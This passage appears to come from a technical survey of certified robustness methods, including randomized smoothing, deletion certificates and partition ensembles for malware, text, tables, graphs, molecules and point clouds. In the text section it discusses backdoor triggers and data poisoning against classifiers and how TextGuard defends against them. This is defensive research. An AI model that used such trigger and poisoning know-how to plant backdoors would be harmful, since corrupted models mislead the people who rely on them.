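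The theorem for appended data also requires a margin that is one vote too small. Suppose a file has four windows, the last of which is one byte short, and the vote is 3 to 1 for "malicious". Appending two bytes completes the fourth window and starts a fifth. If the fourth switches to "harmless" and the fifth also votes "harmless", the result is 2 to 3. The original vote meets Gibert and colleagues' condition for this attack, which is a margin of two, but the correct requirement is three. In a file with hundreds of windows, one vote seldom matters, so the correction would probably reduce the published figures only slightly.

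Gibert and colleagues also report that adding 10,000 bytes reduced the accuracy of an RS-Del detector from 97.8% to 73.8%, while their own detector lost one percentage point. They write that RS-Del deleted 3% of the bytes in this test, but the original RS-Del experiments deleted at least 90%. Unless 3% is a typo for 97%, no vote in the test could have certified even one edit, and the comparison is weak evidence of how RS-Del performs as its designers used it.

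### Matching the deletion rate to the length of a text

Texts vary greatly in length, and a fixed deletion rate suits only some of them. Deleting 90% of the words leaves two words of a 20-word review, but 92 words of a 920-word one. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore increase the rate with length. For a text of n words it is

max( p₀, 1 − k/n )

where p₀ is the lowest permitted rate and k is the average number of words to keep. For film reviews, p₀ was 90% and k was 23. A review of 230 words then loses 90% of its words, one of 460 loses 95%, and one of 920 loses 97.5%. At these rates, a unanimous vote certifies roughly 6, 13 and 27 edited words.

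The fixed-rate proof no longer applies, because an attacker who changes the length also changes the deletion rate. Adding ten words to a 230-word review raises the rate from 90% to 90.4%, so even copies without the added words have slightly different probabilities. AdaptDel's certificate checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r edits. For each one, it calculates the new length and rate, then assumes the winning label's votes came from the copies whose probability falls the most. The radius is the largest r for which the label is guaranteed to stay the same under every combination.

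A variant called AdaptDel+ sorts texts into groups by length and searches the training data for the best number of words to keep in each group. Huang and colleagues compared both versions with CERT-ED, which deletes 90% of the words in every text, and with RanMASK, which masks 90%. All four used the language model RoBERTa and 4,000 copies per certificate, with an error probability of 5%. The table gives the average certified radius in words, with misclassified texts counted as zero. (The paper's main results table mislabels two of the datasets, but a later table shows which is which.)

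| Task | Average length | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings (Yelp) | 134 words | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 words | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 228 words | 5.09 | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 words | 4.83 | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

AdaptDel increased the radius by 14% to 32% compared with CERT-ED, while clean accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. The largest gains came from AdaptDel+ on spam and news, but they may be due more to heavier deletion than to adapting to length. At a 90% deletion rate, CERT-ED cannot certify more than six words however clear the vote is, and its average on spam was already 5.03. Raising AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate to 95% gave an average of 11.58 on spam, close to the 12.35 of AdaptDel+, with slightly higher clean accuracy. A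 fairer test would also run CERT-ED at a 95% deletion rate.

Huang and colleagues also report that the number of texts covered by a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million, so an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only about five more words.

A large radius isn't always desirable for text. "He likes cats" and "He hates cats" differ by one word, and a classifier certified to give both the same label must be wrong about one of them. Changing three words will seldom reverse the meaning of a 230-word review, but it can easily reverse the meaning of a short message.

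### Masking words and hashing words

RanMASK, which Zeng, Xu and colleagues published in 2023, applies randomized ablation to words by replacing random ones with a mask symbol. Its certificate covers only word substitutions, because the masks preserve the length of the text.

Masking seems to offer little in return for this restriction. RanMASK and CERT-ED had nearly the same average radius on three of the four tasks, although CERT-ED also covers insertions and deletions. CERT-ED had slightly higher clean accuracy on all four and was about three to four times as fast because its copies are shorter. There is no sign in these results that a language model benefits from knowing where the missing words were.

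Neither certificate covers backdoor attacks, where the trigger for a text classifier may be a rare word. TextGuard (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defends against these attacks with a partition ensemble. It hashes every word to one of several groups and splits each training text into those groups. It trains one classifier per group, using only that group's words, and splits new texts the same way before the classifiers vote.

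The hash depends on the word, not its position, so an inserted word leaves the other groups unchanged. A trigger of three different words reaches at most three groups, even if the attacker repeats it fifty times. With nine groups and a vote of 8 to 1, the label would still win by at least 5 to 4. This guarantee covers the trigger words but not false labels, because every group from a mislabelled training text gets the false label. Splitting can also separate related words, such as "not" and "good", so that no classifier receives the phrase "not good".

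Hashing single bytes would not work as well for malware. There are only 256 possible byte values, so every group would contain a few values from all over the program, and an attacker could affect every group with a short payload that contains each value once.

### Giving each model its own columns

The columns of a table have fixed names, so they are easier to divide than words or bytes. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) introduced Feature Partition Aggregation, which trains each model on its own set of columns. Deep Partition Aggregation instead divides the rows of the training table.

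The difference matters when data come from several sources. Suppose each column of a weather table comes from a different sensor and an attacker controls one sensor. The attacker can falsify that column in every training row and in the row to be classified. A certificate that counts poisoned rows would treat the entire training set as corrupted. If the columns are divided among the models, the sensor affects only one model and therefore one vote, even if the attacker changes its column both in training and at test time. The margin theorem then applies with an impact factor of 1. The training labels must be trustworthy, since every model uses them.

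On a weather dataset with 128 features, the task was to predict the temperature to within 3°C. The ensemble returned the median of its models' predictions, which stays within the permitted range as long as more than half of the models predict below the upper limit and more than half predict above the lower one. The median certified radius was four features, compared with one for an improved version of randomized ablation, at similar accuracy (76.1% and 75.2%). Ablation also covers only changes at test time. The ensemble did better partly because it could use boosted decision trees, while ablation had to use linear models. But Hammoudeh and Lowd report that their method still did better with linear models too.

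However, one column can become several features. The paper's second table, of house prices in Ames, has 352 features, although the original data have only about 80 columns, presumably because each category became a separate yes-or-no feature. Changing a house from one category to another would then alter two features, which may belong to different models. The median radius of three features would cover only one such change. Keeping all the features from one column in the same model would prevent a single change from affecting two models.

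When there are more than two labels, votes for labels outside the top two don't add to the winner's lead over the runner-up. Hammoudeh and Lowd also use a run-off, in which every model votes again between the two leading labels. To change the result, an attacker must either overturn the second round or push the winner out of the top two in the first. On handwritten digits, where each pixel is a feature, the run-off raised the median radius from 9 pixels to 12.

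### Smoothing decision stumps exactly

Numbers and categories in a table need different treatment when an attacker can change both. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) certifies robustness to changes in both together, for ensembles of decision stumps. A decision stump compares one column with a threshold and returns one of two scores. The ensemble averages its stumps' scores and predicts class 1 if the average is above one half.

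Randomized smoothing normally estimates the vote from samples, but here the vote can be calculated exactly. Gaussian noise affects each numerical column independently, and the normal distribution gives the exact probability that a noisy value lies above a threshold. The algorithm combines the columns one at a time, tracking the probability of every possible total score.

Suppose three stumps use different numerical columns and each return 0 or 1, and a categorical column gives a fourth score, currently 1. Under the noise, the three stumps return 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The average of the four scores is above one half if at least two of the three stumps return 1, which happens with probability 0.902. The Gaussian formula then gives a radius of 1.29σ for the numerical columns.

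The method adds no noise to categories. It calculates the worst-case effect of each categorical column on the total and subtracts the largest effects. If an attacker can reduce the fourth score to 0, all three stumps must return 1, which has probability 0.504, so the radius falls to 0.01σ. This certificate is deterministic and covers a change of category and a small change in the numbers at the same time.

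Horváth and colleagues tested this on Adult, census records used to predict whether a person has a high income. With both classes weighted equally, clean accuracy was 77.5%. Certified accuracy was 61.7% against an attacker who could change any one of eight categorical columns and move the numerical columns by an L2 distance of 0.25. The size of that distance in dollars or years depends on how the columns are scaled.

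A simpler model that uses only the numerical columns is immune to any change of category, and it certified 65.7% at the same distance. The joint model did better at distance 0.5, certifying 53.9% compared with 42.4%. Whether the categories are worth using therefore depends on which columns the attacker can change.

Exact calculation also removes the limit that the sample size places on the certified radius. On a task with two handwritten digits, it increased the average radius by a third compared with using 100,000 samples, and took less than a thousandth of a second per image. But the method requires each stump to use a single column, so it doesn't extend to arbitrary ensembles of decision trees, whose branches combine several columns.

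### Programs learned from a few examples

Some systems learn from a few examples that the user supplies. In programming by example, a spreadsheet user types "Ada" next to "Ada Lovelace" and "Grace" next to "Grace Hopper", and the system infers a program that extracts the first word. If someone changes "Grace" to "Hopper", the rules "first word" and "second word" each fit one example, and the system may choose the wrong rule.

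*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (Si and Zhang, 2026) uses a partition ensemble, called version-space partition aggregation, to protect programming by example against corrupted examples. The method divides the examples into groups, infers a program from each group, and runs all the programs on a fixed list of inputs. Programs that produce the same outputs count as votes for the same answer, even if their code differs. If the leading answer has v₁ votes and the next has v₂, the certified radius is ⌊(v₁ − v₂ − 1)/2⌋ corrupted examples.

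This radius holds only if a corrupted example affects a single group. Si and Zhang warn that a shared preparation step can break this condition. These systems often take building blocks for their programs from the examples, such as a title or a country code that appears in an output. If the system collects these building blocks before dividing the examples into groups, a corrupted row can add a new one to every group's list. The program chosen for several groups may then change, although only one group contains the corrupted row. Si and Zhang avoid this by fixing the list in advance from clean examples, which they acknowledge favours the defence. A real user whose examples might be corrupted would need another trustworthy source for the list.

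The larger obstacle is the small number of examples. With three examples split into three groups, certifying the result against even one corrupted example requires a unanimous vote, and each vote comes from a program inferred from a single example. The example "Ada Lovelace → Ada" is consistent with taking the first word, the first three letters or everything before the space.

On SyGuS, a public collection of programming tasks, the median radius was zero, and an attacker who changed two of three examples defeated the vote on all 79 tasks. In the five SyGuS settings where Si and Zhang measured both, the vote was exactly as accurate as the ordinary system.

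The vote did much better on 30 generated tasks in which only one example separated the intended program from a rival. Changing that example misled the ordinary system every time, but the vote always recovered the intended program. The certified radius was still zero, so these recoveries were not guaranteed. The groups without the changed example could not tell the two programs apart, so they must have chosen the intended one because the system ranks it first when programs fit equally well. When Si and Zhang made the ranking favour the rival, the vote did not recover the intended program on any task.

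No method can fully solve this problem. If two possible intentions differ on only two examples, changing one example in each case can produce the same set, so any system will be wrong in one of the two cases. Language models are just as vulnerable. On 20 generated tasks of the same kind, changing a single example reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 100% to 0%, though the altered examples fitted the wrong rule perfectly.

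### Keeping an explanation stable

Smoothing over a set of examples can also protect the output of an analysis against changes to that set. Researchers studying how a neural network works often look for a circuit, a small group of neurons or connections responsible for a particular behaviour. For example, to find the circuit for recognising crocodiles, they run a search algorithm on a set of crocodile photographs. Replacing a few photographs can produce a noticeably different circuit, which suggests that the circuit found partly reflects the choice of photographs rather than the network.

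Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, apply RS-Del's noise to the set of photographs. They delete each one with probability p, run the search on the rest, and repeat this many times. A neuron belongs to the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs select it, and is excluded if more than a share τ leave it out. Otherwise the method abstains. The stated radius is RS-Del's, with τ in place of the winner's share:

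r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, this gives five inserted, deleted or replaced photographs. According to the theorem, each neuron the method includes or excludes keeps its status under all such changes. But RS-Del's proof shows only that the neuron's share stays above one half, while inclusion requires a share above 0.95.

To see the difference, suppose a simple search algorithm selects a certain neuron unless the set contains one particular photograph. If the original set lacks that photograph, every run selects the neuron. After an attacker inserts it, the photograph survives in 10% of the runs, and the neuron's share falls to 90%. The method now abstains, although the attacker made only one of the five permitted changes. The proof guarantees that five changes or fewer can't turn an included neuron into an excluded one, or the reverse, but the circuit can still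 lose neurons.

The experimental results don't depend on the theorem. On the language model GPT-2, Anani and colleagues found circuits with up to 80% fewer connections than those from ordinary search, at the same or higher accuracy. On image models, accuracy was up to 56% higher on test images of a different kind from the photographs used to find the circuit. Dropping neurons that only some runs select therefore seems useful in practice, but it cannot remove a bias that all the photographs share. If every crocodile photograph also shows a river, every run may select a neuron that detects water.

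## Which features of a data type decide whether each method works?

One corrupted spreadsheet row, one byte inserted into a program or a slight rotation of a point cloud can change every vote in a partition ensemble. The method works only if the data meet four conditions:

1. The input consists of separate units, and the attacker changes only a few of them.
2. Each unit has a key that decides its part, and an attack on other units cannot change this key.
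3. Changing one unit alters few parts, even after all preprocessing.
4. Each part still contains evidence of the correct label.

If one of the first three fails, the certificate is false or covers almost nothing. If only the evidence is missing, the certificate is still correct, but the classifier is inaccurate or ignores whatever the parts divide up.

Gosch and colleagues let a key depend only on the unit itself and on data the attacker cannot change. A key based on a unit's position in a file breaks this rule, and so does one based on the structure of a graph. For example, if a platform divided the links between accounts according to how many links each account has, adding one link to an account with 300 would change the keys of all 300 existing links. Each link that moved would alter both the part it left and the part it joined.

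Preprocessing can do the same damage less visibly. Programs often centre a point cloud by subtracting the average of its points. In a cloud of 1,000 points, moving one point by 1 shifts the average by 0.001. If the ensemble hashes the centred coordinates, every point gets a new hash and every vote may change. Hashing the raw coordinates first and then centring each part separately avoids the problem.

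Preprocessing can also change what a radius measures, whichever method produces it. Lee and colleagues certified a molecule classifier whose input is a Morgan fingerprint, a list of 1,024 yes-or-no entries that record which chemical substructures the molecule contains. Changing one bond affects every substructure that includes it, which can flip several entries. A certificate that covers changes to two entries may therefore not cover a change to a single bond.

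### Thirty parts for twenty bonds

MUTAG is a good test of whether parts still contain evidence of the label. The task is to predict whether a compound causes mutations in bacteria, and its molecules have about 18 atoms and 20 bonds on average. GNNCert divides the bonds into 30 parts, so at least ten parts of a 20-bond molecule contain no bonds. If the hash spreads the bonds evenly, the expected numbers are:

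| Bonds in the part | Number of parts |
|---|---|
| none | 15.2 |
| one | 10.5 |
| two or more | 4.3 |

Every part keeps all the atoms, so the 15 empty parts are identical and the base classifier gives them all the same label, based on the atoms alone. These parts cast half of the votes, so if their label is wrong, the other 15 parts can at best produce a tie.

Even so, Xia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 92% against one changed bond. The parts therefore contain evidence of the label, but most of it probably comes from the atoms. A unanimous vote would certify the prediction against 14 or 15 changed bonds, enough to remove most of the molecule's structure.

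A classifier trained on the atoms alone would be the obvious baseline. Gosch and colleagues include this kind of baseline for citation graphs and discard any part of a certified accuracy curve that falls below it. Xia and colleagues report none for MUTAG, so we can't tell whether their division adds anything to a list of atoms. The test set has only 63 molecules, so 92% means 58 correct, and sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 83% to 97%.

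Using fewer parts would put more bonds in each one. Xia and colleagues tried setting the number of parts to 0.3 times the number of atoms, and report certified accuracies of 90% for one changed bond and 54% for five. The 54% figure can't come from that rule, because certifying five changes takes at least ten parts, and so at least 34 atoms, while the largest molecule in MUTAG has 28.

A related method provides clearer evidence that atoms can substitute for bonds. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) certifies networks that also mark the edges responsible for a label. One task is to detect whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, as half the molecules in the dataset do. The method divides each molecule's edges, 44 on average, into 70 parts, so a part will hardly ever contain all six bonds of a ring. The vote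 was still right for 72.3% of the molecules, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary network. But only 10.2% of the edges it marked belonged to the true explanation, compared with 55.2% without division.

The same parts therefore worked well enough for one task but were useless for the other. To improve the explanations, Li and colleagues add artificial edges to each part. They divide all possible edges between the atoms into the same 70 groups and give each part about 30% of the other groups, whether or not those edges exist in the molecule. The added edges don't depend on the real ones, so an edited edge still alters only one part. This raised the share of correctly marked edges to 46.8%.

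### What randomized smoothing needs

Randomized smoothing needs no keys, but it has three conditions of its own:

1. The noise covers every kind of change the attacker may make.
2. The base classifier can still recognise the noisy copies.
3. Someone can calculate, or at least bound, how much the noisy copies of the original and the attacked input overlap.

Noise that only deletes bonds fails the first condition if an attacker can replace a carbon atom with nitrogen. The new nitrogen appears in every noisy copy of the altered molecule and in no noisy copy of the original. The two sets of noisy copies never overlap, so even a unanimous vote can't certify the prediction against this change.

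Noise can also make copies of MUTAG molecules hard to recognise. Xia and colleagues compared GNNCert with a smoothing method that flips each possible bond with probability 0.3, adding it if it is absent and removing it if it is present. In a molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds, 133 pairs of atoms are not bonded. The noise adds about 40 false bonds and keeps 14 real ones, so about three quarters of the bonds in a copy are false.

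They also tested sparsity-aware smoothing, with deletion and addition probabilities both set to 0.3. These settings produce exactly the same noise, yet the base classifiers' accuracies were 88.9% and 67.9%, so the difference must come from training or implementation. About two thirds of MUTAG's molecules are mutagenic, so a classifier that always predicted "mutagenic" would score close to the lower figure. The higher figure again suggests that the label can mostly be predicted from the atoms. A fairer test of sparsity-aware smoothing would add few or no false bonds, as its designers intended.

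More realistic noise can fail the third condition. Suppose a program altered molecules at random but kept only chemically possible results. The copies would be easier to recognise, but the number of possible alterations would vary between molecules, and so would the probability of each copy. Finding the overlap would require counting the ways to reach each copy from both molecules.

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) avoids a similar difficulty by telling the base classifier which nodes received noise. The calculation then has two parts, the probability that every altered node receives noise and an existing certificate for the noise added to those nodes.

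### Invariance and equivariance

The conditions so far treat every change as an attack, but some changes leave the object exactly as it was. A molecule is just as toxic after a rotation, and the order in which a file lists its atoms has no chemical meaning. A classifier f is **invariant** to a set of such transformations if

f(g·x) = f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in the set.

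Other outputs ought to change along with the input. If a model predicts the force on each atom, rotating the molecule should rotate the forces. If it labels the nodes of a graph, reordering the nodes should reorder the labels. Such a model is **equivariant**:

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

Smoothing doesn't always preserve a base model's invariance or equivariance. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) show that it's sufficient for two conditions to hold together. Transforming an input and then adding noise gives the same distribution as adding noise and then transforming the result, and the rule that combines the outputs is itself equivariant.

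Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction meets the first condition for rotations, reflections, shifts and renumbering. Noise that was stronger vertically than horizontally would still meet it for renumbering, but not for turning an object on its side. Sparsity-aware noise deletes each existing edge with one probability and adds each missing edge with another, so it preserves invariance to renumbering.

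A majority vote over labels meets the second condition, but combining force predictions is harder. Suppose three noisy copies give the two-dimensional forces (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the median of each coordinate gives (0, 0). Rotating the forces by 45°, taking the medians and rotating the result back gives (0.5, 0.5) instead. Schuchardt and colleagues use center smoothing, which returns the centre of the smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs, because this centre rotates with the outputs.

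### Renumbering changes a hashed vote

A partition ensemble that hashes node numbers is not invariant to renumbering, even if its base classifier is. For example, a chain of four carbon atoms numbered 1–2–3–4 has bonds 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. If we assign these bonds to parts as in the six-account example, by dividing 12, 23 and 34 by 3, the remainders are 0, 2 and 1, so each part contains one bond.

Suppose the base classifier votes "toxic" if a part contains exactly one bond and "safe" otherwise. This rule doesn't depend on the numbering. The vote is 3 to 0 for "toxic", with a certified radius of one bond.

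Swapping the last two numbers makes the chain read 1–2–4–3. Bonds 1–2 and 2–4 both have remainder 0, so they go in the same part. Bond 3–4 has remainder 1, and the third part is empty. The vote is now 2 to 1 for "safe", so the label has changed even though the molecule is the same.

The certificate is still correct because its limit applies to numbered bonds, and two of those have changed, with bond 2–3 disappearing and bond 2–4 appearing. But a chemist who reads "robust to one changed bond" would hardly expect a different listing of the same molecule to change the answer.

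Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on node order. With five random orders, its average accuracy on the benzene task was 72.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy varied little, but the predicted labels of individual molecules can still change with node order if the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out, and the paper doesn't report how many labels changed.

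Finding a better key is difficult. If a key depends only on the unit and stays the same under a symmetry, any two units that the symmetry can turn into each other must have the same key and share a part. Shifting a cloud can move any point to the position of any other, so a key unchanged by shifts would put all the points in one part. But rotation about a fixed centre preserves each point's distance from the centre, so a key based on the rounded distance could work, except for points close to a rounding boundary.

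Renumbering can turn any carbon–carbon bond into any other, unless the atoms have further features to tell them apart. Gosch and colleagues' hash of node features ignores numbering and works well on citation graphs, where papers contain different words. In MUTAG, it would put all the carbon–carbon bonds, which are most of the bonds, in one part. Chemistry software can number atoms in a standard order computed from the whole molecule, but changing one bond may then renumber many atoms, which breaks the condition on keys.

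A defender could restore invariance by averaging the vote over random numberings. Each vote would then come from a random subset of the bonds, so the method would become a form of randomized ablation. Its certificate would be probabilistic unless the defender could compute the average exactly.

### Using invariance to enlarge a certificate

If a smoothed classifier is exactly invariant, its certificate covers more inputs than the original proof establishes. In *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, Schuchardt and Günnemann start from an ordinary certificate with L2 radius r. If a rotation or shift can bring an altered point cloud to within r of the original, the altered cloud must have the same label as the original, because the rotation or shift doesn't change the classifier's output.

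For shifts, this means subtracting the average movement of the points before measuring the attack. If every point in a cloud of 1,024 moves by 1 in the same direction, the L2 size of the change is 32 before the subtraction and zero after it. If only one point moves by 1, the subtraction reduces the size only from 1 to 0.9995. Using the invariance therefore helps with movement that the points share but does almost nothing against an attack on a single point.

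For rotations, a standard calculation finds the angle that best aligns the two clouds. Schuchardt and Günnemann tested this on ModelNet40 and on point clouds of handwritten digits, using noise with σ = 0.1. They altered each cloud by a random change of L2 size 0.1 and then rotated it by up to 10°. The ordinary certificate covered almost none of the altered clouds at 2°, while the enlarged one covered nearly the same share at every angle. ModelNet40 clouds are large relative to the noise. Rotating one by 2° typically produces an L2 change of about 0.5, but with the 10,000 copies used here, the ordinary radius could not exceed 0.32.

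Invariance may also improve the proof itself. The worst-case base classifier in the Gaussian proof has a flat boundary, so it is generally not invariant. Allowing only invariant classifiers can't make the worst case worse and may make it milder. For shifts, the resulting guarantee is the same as the one obtained by subtracting the average movement. For rotations, the guarantee is strictly better, but the gain is large only when the noise is large compared with the object. In one artificial case with a tiny object, σ = 0.5 and 80% of the votes, the certified change in scale rose from about 0.4 to 0.73. In the tests with rotated clouds, no sample needed the stronger proof.

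The simple enlargement works with any certificate if the classifier is exactly invariant. If PointGuard's base classifier were invariant to rotation, its vote over random subsets would be too. A certificate for 79 added points would then cover 79 added points together with any rotation. PointCert can't benefit this way, because rotation changes its hashes.

The proof requires exact invariance, and training on rotated examples usually makes a network only approximately invariant. Schuchardt and Günnemann built the invariance into their model. After adding the noise, they centred each point cloud, aligned it with its main axes and combined the network's outputs for the possible orientations.

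Invariance is useful only if the task has the same symmetry. A rotation-invariant classifier can't distinguish a 6 from a 9 that is the same shape turned upside down, as Schuchardt and colleagues point out in their later paper.

### Measuring distance when the answer should move too

Schuchardt and colleagues change the definition of distance to match the task. If d is an ordinary measure of change, the new distance between x and x′ is

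min over g of d(x, g·x′),

the smallest distance that remains after aligning the two inputs as well as possible. The two numberings of the carbon chain are two bond changes apart under the ordinary measure and zero apart under the new one. For graphs, this gives the graph edit distance, the number of edges one must add or delete to make two graphs identical up to renumbering.

The outputs need aligning as well. If an attacker rotates a molecule by 90° and moves its atoms slightly, the predicted forces should rotate by 90°, and a model whose forces stayed the same would be wrong. The definition therefore reverses the rotation before comparing the forces. A prediction is robust if

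d_out( f(x), g⁻¹·f(g·x′) ) ≤ δ

for every x′ within the permitted distance of x and every transformation g, where d_out measures the difference between two outputs and g⁻¹ reverses g.

If a model is exactly equivariant, g⁻¹·f(g·x′) equals f(x′), so an ordinary robustness certificate also covers perturbed inputs that have been transformed by a symmetry g, such as a renumbering of a graph's nodes. This holds even though deciding whether two graphs are within a given edit distance is NP-hard. With an ordinary graph neural network as the base classifier, a sparsity-aware radius of six edges covers every graph within six edits, however its nodes are numbered, while a GNNCert radius of six covers only graphs that keep the original numbering.

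Schuchardt and colleagues also certified force predictions for eight small molecules, using noise with a standard deviation of one femtometre. For atom movements with a total L2 distance of up to two femtometres, the average bound on the change in the forces was between 2 and 13 times smaller than the model's ordinary error. These movements are extremely small compared with a carbon–carbon bond, which is about 150,000 femtometres long. Schuchardt and colleagues present the result mainly as protection against measurement and simulation errors.

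More noise covers larger movements, but the bound on the forces grows roughly in proportion. With 100 times as much noise, the permitted movement would still be only about a thousandth of a bond length, and the bound would be around 8 to 50 times the model's ordinary error.

### The conditions by data type

| Data | Key for a partition ensemble | Evidence in one part | Noise with a known overlap | Can the classifier recognise the copies? |
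|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large graph, labels for nodes | permanent node number | node features, but few links | deleting edges, adding a few | yes, if false edges are rare |
| Small molecule | atom number, if it never changes | atoms, but hardly any bonds | deleting bonds | often, if the atoms reveal the label |
| Point cloud | exact coordinates, which fail if all points move | enough, after training on parts | Gaussian noise for small movements, random subsets for a few points | yes, after suitable training |
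| Text | the word itself | separate words, but few phrases | deleting or masking words | usually for long texts, less so for short ones |
| Program | place within a padded section, which shifts after an insertion | often enough | deleting bytes | yes on one malware dataset, less well on another |
| Table row | column name | enough, if columns overlap in content | Gaussian noise for numbers, hiding cells | depends on how many columns matter |
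| Set of examples | content of the example | too little, if there are only a few | deleting examples | only with many examples |

The entries depend on the task as well as the data. A list of atoms may be enough to tell whether a compound is mutagenic, but not which bonds form a ring.

### A molecule with bonds and coordinates

Suppose a file lists the positions of a molecule's 20 atoms and the 20 bonds between them. Someone may make a sparse change by adding a few false bonds, while measurement error is a dense change because it moves every atom slightly.

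A partition ensemble can divide a molecule's bonds among its parts if each atom has a permanent number. But every part also contains all the atoms and their positions, so error in measuring the positions changes every part. Dividing the positions as well doesn't help, because the error still changes every part that contains a position. The certificate for bonds therefore holds only if the positions don't change.

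If the software instead infers the bonds from the atoms' positions and then discards the positions, small movements change the classifier's input only when the distance between two atoms is close to the cut-off for a bond. But moving one atom a long way can change several bonds, and the classifier no longer receives the molecule's exact shape.

Smoothing can handle both changes if it deletes bonds at random and adds Gaussian noise to the positions. Suppose it deletes each bond with probability 0.9, the winning label has a share pA of the votes, and the attacker adds r bonds. All r vanish from a copy with probability 0.9^r, after which only the movement of the atoms distinguishes it from a copy of the original. If the total L2 movement is δ, the label keeps at least

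0.9^r × Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − δ/σ )

of the votes, and it is safe if this exceeds one half. With pA = 0.95, the limits are:

| Bonds added | Movement of all atoms covered at the same time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64σ |
| 3 | 1.16σ |
| 5 | 0.62σ |
| 6 | 0.08σ |

Carbon–carbon bonds are about 1.5 ångströms long (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), so we set σ to 0.1 ångströms. If each of the 20 atoms moves by 0.01 ångströms, the total displacement, measured by the Euclidean norm, is 0.045 ångströms, or 0.45σ. The same vote then covers this error plus five false bonds, but not six. If the base classifier is invariant to rotating the molecule and renumbering its atoms, the guarantee covers those changes too.

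The noisy copies might also be easy enough to recognise. The noise removes about 18 of the 20 bonds, but the atoms' positions remain accurate enough for a network to infer most of the missing bonds from the distances between atoms. Experiments would have to determine whether a trained network would reach 95% agreement.

Smoothing can't certify a prediction against an attacker who can place one atom anywhere. Moving an atom by one bond length is a change of 15σ, while 100,000 noisy copies can certify at most 3.81σ. The smoothing method of Scholten and colleagues covers attacks limited in both the number of altered atoms and the size of the change, but the change must still be small compared with the noise.

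A guarantee that covers arbitrary moves requires hiding whole atoms. If each copy keeps 8 of the 20 atoms, one altered atom appears in 40% of the copies, and a vote of 0.95 to 0.05 withstands that. With two altered atoms, 65% of the copies contain at least one, which no vote can withstand. Hiding 12 of 20 atoms discards a lot of information to protect against one altered atom, and for some tasks the guarantee would be undesirable anyway. For example, methanol and ethanol differ by a single carbon atom if hydrogen is ignored, and a toxicity classifier should tell them apart.

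## How do the certified radii compare?

Three papers that introduced partition ensembles also tested them against randomized smoothing on the same data. The partition ensembles won most of these tests:

| Data and attack | Partition ensemble | Smoothing methods | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 with 10,000 points per object, up to 50 points added, deleted or modified | PointCert, 400 parts | PointGuard with subsets of 256 points, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 | certified accuracy of 79%, against 0% for both rivals |
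| Eight sets of graphs, edges added or deleted | GNNCert, 30 parts | three methods with 1,000 noisy graphs each | GNNCert ahead in most cases |
| Four networks of papers or products, injected nodes with up to five edges each | AGNNCert | node-aware bi-smoothing with 50,000 noisy graphs | edge-centric version about level, node-centric version well ahead |

In each test, the designers of the partition ensemble chose the settings for both sides, and the outcome depends heavily on those settings.

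### One part or many subsets?

Zhang and colleagues explain PointCert's lead by noting that a changed point affects only one or two parts but many random subsets. Xia and colleagues give the same explanation for graphs, where a changed edge affects few parts but many noisy graphs. But smoothing also uses many more votes, so the methods should be compared by the share of votes a change can affect. With 400 parts, each point belongs to 0.25% of them. If each random subset contains 25 of the 10,000 points, each point also belongs to 0.25% of the subsets.

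A hash function scatters the points, so a part of about 25 points looks much like a random subset of 25. The same base classifier should therefore produce similar vote shares on both. Suppose 75% of the votes go to the winner and 15% to the runner-up, a lead of 0.6. With 400 parts, the margin is 240 votes, enough for 120 added or 60 modified points. For random subsets, the ablation formula requires that an attack reach less than 30% of the subsets. Modifying 141 points reaches 29.9% of them and modifying 142 reaches 30.1%, so the radius is 141. The conditions for added and deleted points also favour the subsets:

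| Attack | 400 parts | Random subsets of 25, exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| modify points | 60 | 141 |
| add points | 120 | 189 |
| delete points | 120 | 359 |

An attacker who knows the hash function can aim every change at a different part. Modifying 60 points can then alter 120 of the 400 parts, or 30% of the votes. Only 14% of the random subsets contain any of the same 60 points, partly because some subsets contain several of them.

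PointGuard also beat PointCert in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests with real attacks. The attacker deleted thousands of points, which left PointCert's parts much smaller, while every PointGuard subset still had 256 points.

### Sampling error and subset size

PointCert counts all its votes because the 400 parts define the classifier. PointGuard has to estimate the vote shares from a sample, which shrinks its radius. The next table shows the number of modified points covered when the two confidence bounds share an error probability of 0.1%.

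| Vote shares | 400 parts | Subsets, exact | 10,000 sampled subsets | 400 sampled subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 15% | 60 | 141 | 134 | about 100 |
| 50% to 40% | 10 | 20 | 13 | none |

When the vote is clear, random subsets still give a larger certified radius than PointCert, even with only 400 samples. When the vote is close, 400 samples are too few to establish which label leads, so PointCert has the larger radius.

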